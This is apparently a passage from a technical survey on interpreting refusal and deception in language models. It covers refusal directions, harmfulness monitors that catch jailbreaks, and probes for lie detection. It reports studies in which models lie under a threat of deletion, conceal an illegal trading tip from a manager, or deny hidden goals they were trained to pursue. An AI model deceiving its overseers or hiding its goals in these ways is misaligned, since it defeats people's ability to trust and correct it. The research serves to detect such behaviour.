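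If the 11 directions were equally long and had an average cosine of 0.5, the shared part would account for (1 + 10 × 0.5)/11, or 55%, of their squared length. But a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that refusals share anything. All but one of the directions are computed by subtracting an average taken over prompts from the same benign pool. If the averages for each kind of request and for the benign prompts were scattered at random in a high-dimensional space, any two of these directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 because they share a baseline.

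The better evidence that the directions share a common part is that adding any of them makes the model refuse. Joad and colleagues describe the effects as nearly identical. At the strength they used for their main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of benign ones whichever direction they added. But rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences between directions. At less than a third of that strength, the refusal rate on benign prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so the directions differ in how strongly they act.

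The directions also differ in the reasons the model gives for refusing. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for questions that treat the model as a person made the model cite its limitations in every refusal. The safety directions mostly produced refusals on ethical grounds. The pattern was less clear in Llama. The part specific to each kind of request therefore affects what the model says even when it hardly affects whether the model refuses.

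Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a better design for separating the common part from the specific one in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, another asks for something unsafe, and the other two are their answerable counterparts. The two refusal shifts have separate baselines, so they don't share the artifact just described. At the layer where the cosine between them was highest, it was still 0.70 to 0.79 in six models.

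As with the Assistant axes in different languages, the cosine sets a minimum for the interaction. The interaction with the type of refusal accounts for at least 10% to 15% of the variance due to refusal. This share isn't comparable with the 70% for harm words, because Son and colleagues first averaged over the topics, which removed any interaction with topic.

The two kinds of refusal aren't interchangeable. A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this gap. The knowledge prompts were also easier to classify when probes were trained and tested on the same kind of prompt, with 95% to 96% accuracy compared with 82% to 86% for the safety prompts. That accounts for some of the asymmetry, and a misplaced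 threshold may account for more.

Researchers have also studied how many directions it takes to control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that a single direction was enough for safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but that several distinct directions worked about equally well.

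These results are compatible. Suppose that the log odds of refusal increase linearly with ⟨w, h⟩ for some fixed vector w. Adding a vector v then changes the log odds in proportion to ⟨w, v⟩. If w is (1, 0), the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same effect even though they are perpendicular. Finding several effective directions therefore doesn't imply several mechanisms, even if the angles between them are large. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) finds a way to control refusal that moves activations far from the usual refusal direction, but notes that two directions chosen separately in a space of 3,584 dimensions are almost perpendicular by default.

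Refusals that the safety direction fails to control are stronger evidence against a single refusal direction. Wang and colleagues told models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Directions derived from safety refusals did not fully account for these instructed refusals, and even five directions derived from examples of general refusals did not reliably control them. But the safety directions came from activations at the end of a prompt and the general ones from activations at the end of a complete response, so some of the difference may reflect where they measured the activations rather than the type of refusal.

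### Harmfulness and refusal

In most of these designs, the model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are the same factor. Separating them takes a two-by-two grid that also includes harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. In such a grid, the interaction is equal in the "harmful, refused" and "harmless, answered" cells. Subtracting one from the other therefore cancels the interaction and leaves

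(main-effect difference for harm) + (main-effect difference for refusal)

The standard refusal direction is this sum, and a researcher who has only those two cells can't divide it.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at two positions for harmful and harmless requests, including both refused and answered examples of each. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn, they were closer to harmless requests that the model had answered. The activations thus seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from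 the second.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request. The unchanged "No" is less conclusive because refusals also typically begin with "No", and a direction that promotes such words could hide a change in the assessment.

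Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a monitor based on harmfulness can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. On persuasion jailbreaks, the detector in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also found separate sets of features for harm and refusal, with the harm features helping to activate the refusal features.

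We can estimate how strongly harm and refusal interact from figures reported by Joad and colleagues. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference between refused and answered harmless prompts had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the standard refusal direction, and about 0.28 with the difference between refused and answered harmful prompts. The two differences are the simple effects of refusal at each level of harm. Since their cosine is 0.28, the interaction accounts for at least 36% of the variance due to refusal in a balanced grid, or about a third after correcting for noise.

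This estimate has a weakness that the word experiment avoids. The researchers didn't decide which prompts the model would refuse, so refused and answered prompts may differ in other ways. For example, harmless prompts that a model refuses often sound dangerous, so the difference between the two groups may come from their wording as well as from the refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked whether refusal depends on a model's broader representation of right and wrong. In OLMo-3-7B, the refusal direction ranked in the lowest tenth of directions by variance, yet intervening on it changed refusal and barely affected moral judgments. A decomposition that kept only the largest sources of variance could easily have dropped this direction.

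The direction that distinguishes refusing from answering had a cosine of 0.10 with the direction for moral approval or disapproval in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. The activations at this token vary along only about 10 to 15 effective dimensions, so two random directions would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.2. The cosines therefore show no detectable overlap. This is a weaker conclusion than active separation, which is how Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values.

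Reblitz-Richardson provided more direct evidence by swapping progressively larger parts of OLMo's moral representation between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgments more, but changed its refusals no more than swapping the harm direction alone. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on harm and not on moral content in general. In a similar but less extensive test on Llama, refusal did respond to the broader moral content.

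## Deception: a relation between belief and assertion

In most work on lie detection in language models, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. The model counts as believing a statement is false if it represents the statement as false and would say so if it had no reason not to, even without anything like human conviction. Deception is broader, since a speaker can also mislead with true statements or by leaving things out.

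### Two grids for the same lie

Take a yes/no question, and let the factors be the answer the model believes and the answer it gives.

| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes yes | honest | lie |
| Believes no | lie | honest |

Lying is the exclusive-or of belief and answer, so it has no main effect in a balanced version of this belief grid. A probe also can't rank lies above honest answers by adding up evidence about the two factors. If believing yes adds w to the probe's score and answering yes adds v, a lie scores w or v and an honest answer scores w + v or 0. Subtracting an honest answer's score from a lie's gives w, −w, v or −v. These gaps are symmetric around zero, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 if the noise is the same in every cell. A linear probe with a higher AUC on this grid must be using an interaction between belief and answer.

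An additive score can still detect lies that all go in one direction. If belief and answer are each coded as 0 or 1, answer minus belief is 1 when the model affirms something it doesn't believe, −1 when it denies something it believes, and 0 when it is honest. This difference is additive, but its absolute value, which is 1 for both kinds of lie, is an exclusive-or. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures a graded version, using models' reported belief in an answer and their commitment to defending it. When prompts asked for incorrect content, average belief in the deceptive answers was 0.05 to 0.12, while average commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. An additive score could find these answers, but it would put denials of believed content at the other end of the scale, with honest answers in between.

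Experimenters can't set a model's beliefs directly, so they usually vary an instruction. For questions the model can answer correctly, varying the instruction gives a different grid.

| | Gives the true answer | Gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest | honest, obedient | lie, disobedient |
| Told to deceive | honest, disobedient | lie, obedient |

In this instruction grid, lying is a main effect (the difference between the columns) and obedience is the interaction. But models mostly do as they are told, so their own responses fall mainly in the two obedient cells, where the model lies exactly when it is told to deceive. The difference in mean activations between those cells therefore includes the full effect of the instruction's wording. If the researcher instead keeps the honest instruction and writes both true and false answers for the model, lying coincides with disobedience.

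The prompts in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tell models to judge true and false statements either correctly or incorrectly. An obedient model then produces all four combinations of belief and answer, but only the two obedient cells of the instruction grid. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer, "True" or "False", with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), but that answer is only one of the factors of a lie.

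*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a formula for how often the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree. If both instructions are equally common, the labels agree in a fraction ½[(1 − p) + q] of cases, where p is the rate of lying under the honest instruction and q is the rate under the deceptive one. For a model that lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 65% under the deceptive one, the labels agree in 80% of cases. Only the other 20% could show which label a probe follows.

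### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

A common deception probe, introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, compares activations after two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person. The researcher then supplies the same response in both conditions, such as "The blue whale is the…", and leaves out its last five tokens so that the probe isn't trained on the part that settles whether the statement is true. The honest and deceptive examples therefore differ only in the instruction, and the probe learns the instruction's main effect.

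These probes nevertheless work well on some tests. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, layer, facts and tokens. They ran an analysis of variance on the probes' AUCs, not on the activations. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while layer, facts and tokens explained less than 3% each. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

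They also wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Instruction pair | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

If the pair and the dataset contributed additively to the AUC, the same pair would be best on every dataset. The gain from 0.721 to 0.797 therefore suggests an interaction between them, though choosing the best of 16 probes after seeing the results inflates the gain. Some of the gain is real, because when Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the best pair on one half was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

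The choice of instruction pair mattered least when a prompt told the model to convince the user of something false, where the standard pair had an AUC of 0.984. It mattered most for facts the model knew but had a reason to contradict, where the standard pair scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best type-specific pair scored 0.697. Probes trained on part of the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In those nine, a linear direction could therefore separate the classes almost perfectly, but it differed from the direction the instructions gave.

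Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the evidence fits obedience to instructions at least as well. In one example, the model is prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flags a truthful admission as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify truth-telling as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Jayabahu ran a more direct control, inserting responses that stated no value and so could not be lies. Probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

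### Threats and hidden words

A threat gives a model a reason to lie without exactly ordering it to. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) tested such a threat on QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The system prompt stated a claim and warned the model that it would be deleted if it leaked the truth. A neutral version left out the threat, and a third said the model could choose to lie or be honest. Under the threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time on each of six topics.

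One study computed a deception vector by subtracting the neutral activation from the threat activation for each of 400 claims and taking the first principal component of the differences. A classifier using this vector was 89% accurate. But the test used threat prompts and prompts that offered a choice, and in the baseline run the model never lied when offered the choice. The classifier could therefore have reached this accuracy by detecting the threat rather than deception.

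The steering result is stronger. Adding the vector in layers 39 to 55 raised the rate of lying from 0 to 40% when the prompt offered a choice, so the vector contains something that promotes lying. In the published example, the model reasons that it should lie because the user wants it to. This looks more like obedience to an imagined request than a strategy for avoiding deletion.

Wang and colleagues cross the threat with true and false claims, so they could have measured an interaction, but they don't report one. It is also unclear whether their vector captures the main effect of the threat, because their description of the method fits principal component analysis with or without subtracting the average first. Subtracting it, as is normally done, would remove the main effect and leave only the variation in the threat's effect between claims. Without that step, the first component would mostly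 be the main effect.

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) looked for groups of features that act together. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one of the model's feed-forward blocks using interpretable features, which lets researchers trace how features influence each other across layers. In each of 100 prompts, they gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it that the string needed to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted any response that didn't reveal the string as deceptive. A model can keep a secret on request without asserting anything false, so the study is about instructed withholding rather than a mismatch between belief and assertion.

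Lim and colleagues found 112 features that could switch the behavior on or off, and traced the connections between the ten most common. Two of these, labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", fed into many of the others. They steered these two together and compared the result with steering each of the 28 possible pairs of the other eight.

| Steering | The two central features | Average of 28 other pairs |
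|---|---|---|
| Against withholding: prompts that switched to revealing | 100% | 45.8% |
| Towards withholding: prompts that switched to hiding | 17.3% | 3.7% |

The comparison shows that this pair is more influential than the others, but not that its features interact. Steering both features switched 100% of the withholding prompts, so the interaction would be zero if one feature alone switched 60% and the other 40%, +100 points if neither did anything alone, and −100 points if each was sufficient alone. The main results don't include the single-feature effects needed to tell these cases apart.

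The features may also not form a simple scale from openness to secrecy. When Lim and colleagues strengthened all ten common features, the model revealed the string on half the prompts where it had previously withheld it. They tested only one steering strength, which multiplied the original activation by six, so this may be a side effect of steering too strongly.

### Separating truth from obedience

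Jayabahu built a game that separates the truth, the required answer and the situation. The prompt contains a secret bit, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the bit and rivals the opposite. The code assigning letters to bit values changed on every trial, so a probe couldn't succeed just by reading the next letter.

The required answer is the true bit with allies and its opposite with rivals. A probe trained only on ally trials therefore cannot distinguish the true bit from the required answer. In a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to rivals on every test trial, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer. A probe trained on both roles scored 1.000 on the same activations, although it had about twice as many examples. As with negation, a probe trained on one level of a factor failed at the other level.

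The truth here is the exclusive-or of the required answer and the role, so no linear combination of those two alone could have produced the second result. The model might have copied the bit from the prompt, but in another version it had to infer the bit from a comparison. In that version, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers of a Gemma model prompted to deceive, though this model lied less consistently.

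A monitor built this way could read the belief with a probe, read the answer from the text, and compare them. This computes the interaction outside the model, so the monitor would not need a direction for lying. Jayabahu's steering tests show why the truth direction might still be a poor way to change the answer. When the model was told to deceive and the bit was 1, adding the direction trained on both roles at layer 32 moved the rate of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. The direction trained on allies moved it between 16% and 93%, perhaps because it partly encodes the answer itself.

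von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on answers by characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the standard comparison, true answers came from the default assistant and false ones from the character, so the system prompt gave the label away. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. A separate compliance test made the false answer the obedient one. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)" to "[11]".

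| Probe's training data, Llama 3.3 70B | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

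Seven of the eight older probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, so they ranked obedient falsehoods as more truthful than disobedient truths. The eighth scored 0.956, but it had ranked answers the wrong way round in the standard comparison.

The new probe is also trained on true and false statements, but adds questions for which the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. Its training data therefore cover all four cells of the instruction grid, so its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. Its results with the characters are more informative, since it scored at least 0.900 in each of three models. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

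These scores also depend on whose belief counts. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie relative to what the default assistant believes. If a flat-earther persona changes what the model represents as true, then belief depends on an interaction between persona and statement. A probe that classifies the character as honest would then be correct under a definition based on the character's beliefs.

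### Is there a belief to contradict?

A model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it without representing it as false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models and checked the reasoning each one writes before answering (its chain of thought). One model believes that the user is a woman and chooses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender.

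They compared these models with a large set of prompted lies, which used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying.

| Detector, median balanced accuracy | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The instruction-pair probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so part of its failure came from a misplaced threshold. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the prompt instead of training it into the model, this probe remained near chance, but the "Did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85. The instruction-pair probe therefore seems to have failed because the kind of lie was new, and the "Did you lie?" probe because the model had been trained to tell it.

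Cooney and colleagues point out that checking a model's belief is already a form of lie detection. Their method favors beliefs that appear in the chain of thought, which partly explains why another language model reached 0.82 by reading the reasoning.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a causal framework to separate four claims that a deceptive-looking output might seem to support: that the model had an earlier commitment, that it preferred the false answer, that it preferred this answer because it would mislead someone, and that the strategy was the model's own. The experiments used Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

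The deferred-commitment experiment tests whether a hidden choice exists before anyone asks about it. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which it had chosen, the model spread its answers over the ten options. If the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Without that statement, every run had the same text and therefore the same activations up to the question, so no run could contain its own secret number. The belief factor therefore has no level for the model's answers to contradict, even though answers that change from one question to the next look like lies about the number.

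Random sampling can also produce a falsehood that the model ranked below the truth. Shkolnikov asked factual questions about an equipment log. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five responses was false.

To test whether misleading someone matters, Shkolnikov adapted a scenario in which an AI trader acts on an illegal tip and then reports to a manager. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 in Qwen, if the manager didn't already know about it. This effect was 59 and 25 points when concealing meant answering "No", but 8 and 1 points when it meant answering "Yes". If the manager's not knowing shifts the model towards concealment by c and towards the word "No" by n, the two wordings give c + n and c − n. For Gemma, c is then about 33 and n about 25, and for Qwen they are 13 and 12. Much of what looks like deception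 when only one wording is tested may therefore be a preference for a word.

Giving the models an objective and circumstances that favored concealment had much less effect than also telling them to conceal, which raised the preference by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Directions found from explicit instructions may therefore not capture lies that a model works out for itself. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective belongs to the model. That standard may be too strict, since every objective a model has comes from its training or its prompt, and a monitor doesn't need to settle whose objective it is.

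### Lying as a variable of its own

The belief grid doesn't rule out a simple direction for lying. A model might compute "what I am saying is false" and store it along one direction, perhaps because this helps it keep a story consistent. A linear probe could then read it directly, as with other exclusive-or features. To establish this, researchers would have to show that the direction separates lies from honest statements when belief, answer and instruction vary independently, and that it works for lies with different causes. They would also have to show that changing it alters something that depends on lying, such as a later confession, without altering the belief or the original answer.

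*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on the first two points. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts, and about three quarters add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. After the model has answered accurately or inaccurately, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". All four combinations of accuracy and reply occur, so these transcripts cover every cell of the belief grid.

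Their method of scoring is also well suited to finding interactions. They run the probe once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", and take the difference. Let t be +1 if the earlier answer was accurate and −1 if not, let r be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and let c be anything else about the transcript. If the probe's score is

c + A·t + B·r + G·t·r

then the difference is 2B + 2G·t. Both c and the main effect of accuracy cancel, and B is the same for every transcript. Only the interaction G can separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

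On this measure, linear probes detected hidden side tasks by AI agents with an AUC of 0.89 in Kimi K3. More complex probes, which combined many tokens and layers, reached 0.98. In the other larger models, the linear probes were within 0.05 of the best probes. The activations thus contain an interaction between what the model did and what it says it did. This interaction might still represent something other than lying, such as how unexpected the reply is. The likelihood and compliance tests of von Klinski and colleagues could help separate these explanations.

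Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader could identify from the text. They used eight versions of one Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A complex probe had to distinguish denials of the model's own goal from denials of goals it didn't have. Its AUC was above 0.90 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Seven of the eight versions came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes had done much worse, but both the data and the probes changed, so it is unclear which explains the improvement. The model's probability of admitting that it had lied distinguished the denials about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908.

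Every answer in this test is a denial, so the model lies exactly when it has the goal. A probe could therefore partly succeed by detecting a familiar goal. Adding cases where the model truthfully admits to the goal would test this.

In one of the eight models, the hidden goal depended on the system prompt. The model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers and behaved normally with free users. At the same false alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona shown to free users does not believe it has the goal. If so, whether a sentence is a lie would depend on persona as well as on belief and assertion.

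If models represented belief and answer but never combined them, a probe that multiplies pairs of features should detect lies much better than a linear one. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two on four kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probe with feature products had an average AUC of 0.42, and the linear probe 0.47. Linear probes trained on part of each test dataset averaged 0.93. The main obstacle was therefore transfer between kinds of lie rather than the linear probe's lack of feature products, though the probes trained on the test datasets could also have used features specific to each dataset.

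Models do seem to use some of the same components when they lie for different reasons. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much they contribute when a model agrees with a user's false claim, and again by how much they contribute when a prompt tells it to lie. The rank correlation between the two lists ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across seven models. Heads that write large outputs in every task would raise this correlation, but the top heads in the two lists also overlapped at least 5.5 times as often as expected by chance.

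A probe for lies may also detect lies that someone else told. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed text written by Gemini agents. The probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979. GLM held no belief that Gemini was contradicting, so the probe must have detected signs of falsification in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained mostly on data from models other than the one they were probing. Despite its high AUC, the probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the falsified cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% with false alarms on 1%.

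An intervention could distinguish recognizing a lie from telling one. A researcher could let a model lie, remove only the interaction between belief and answer from its activations, and then ask the model whether its statement was true. If the model could still give the correct answer but no longer identified its earlier statement as false, it would have been using a variable for lying.
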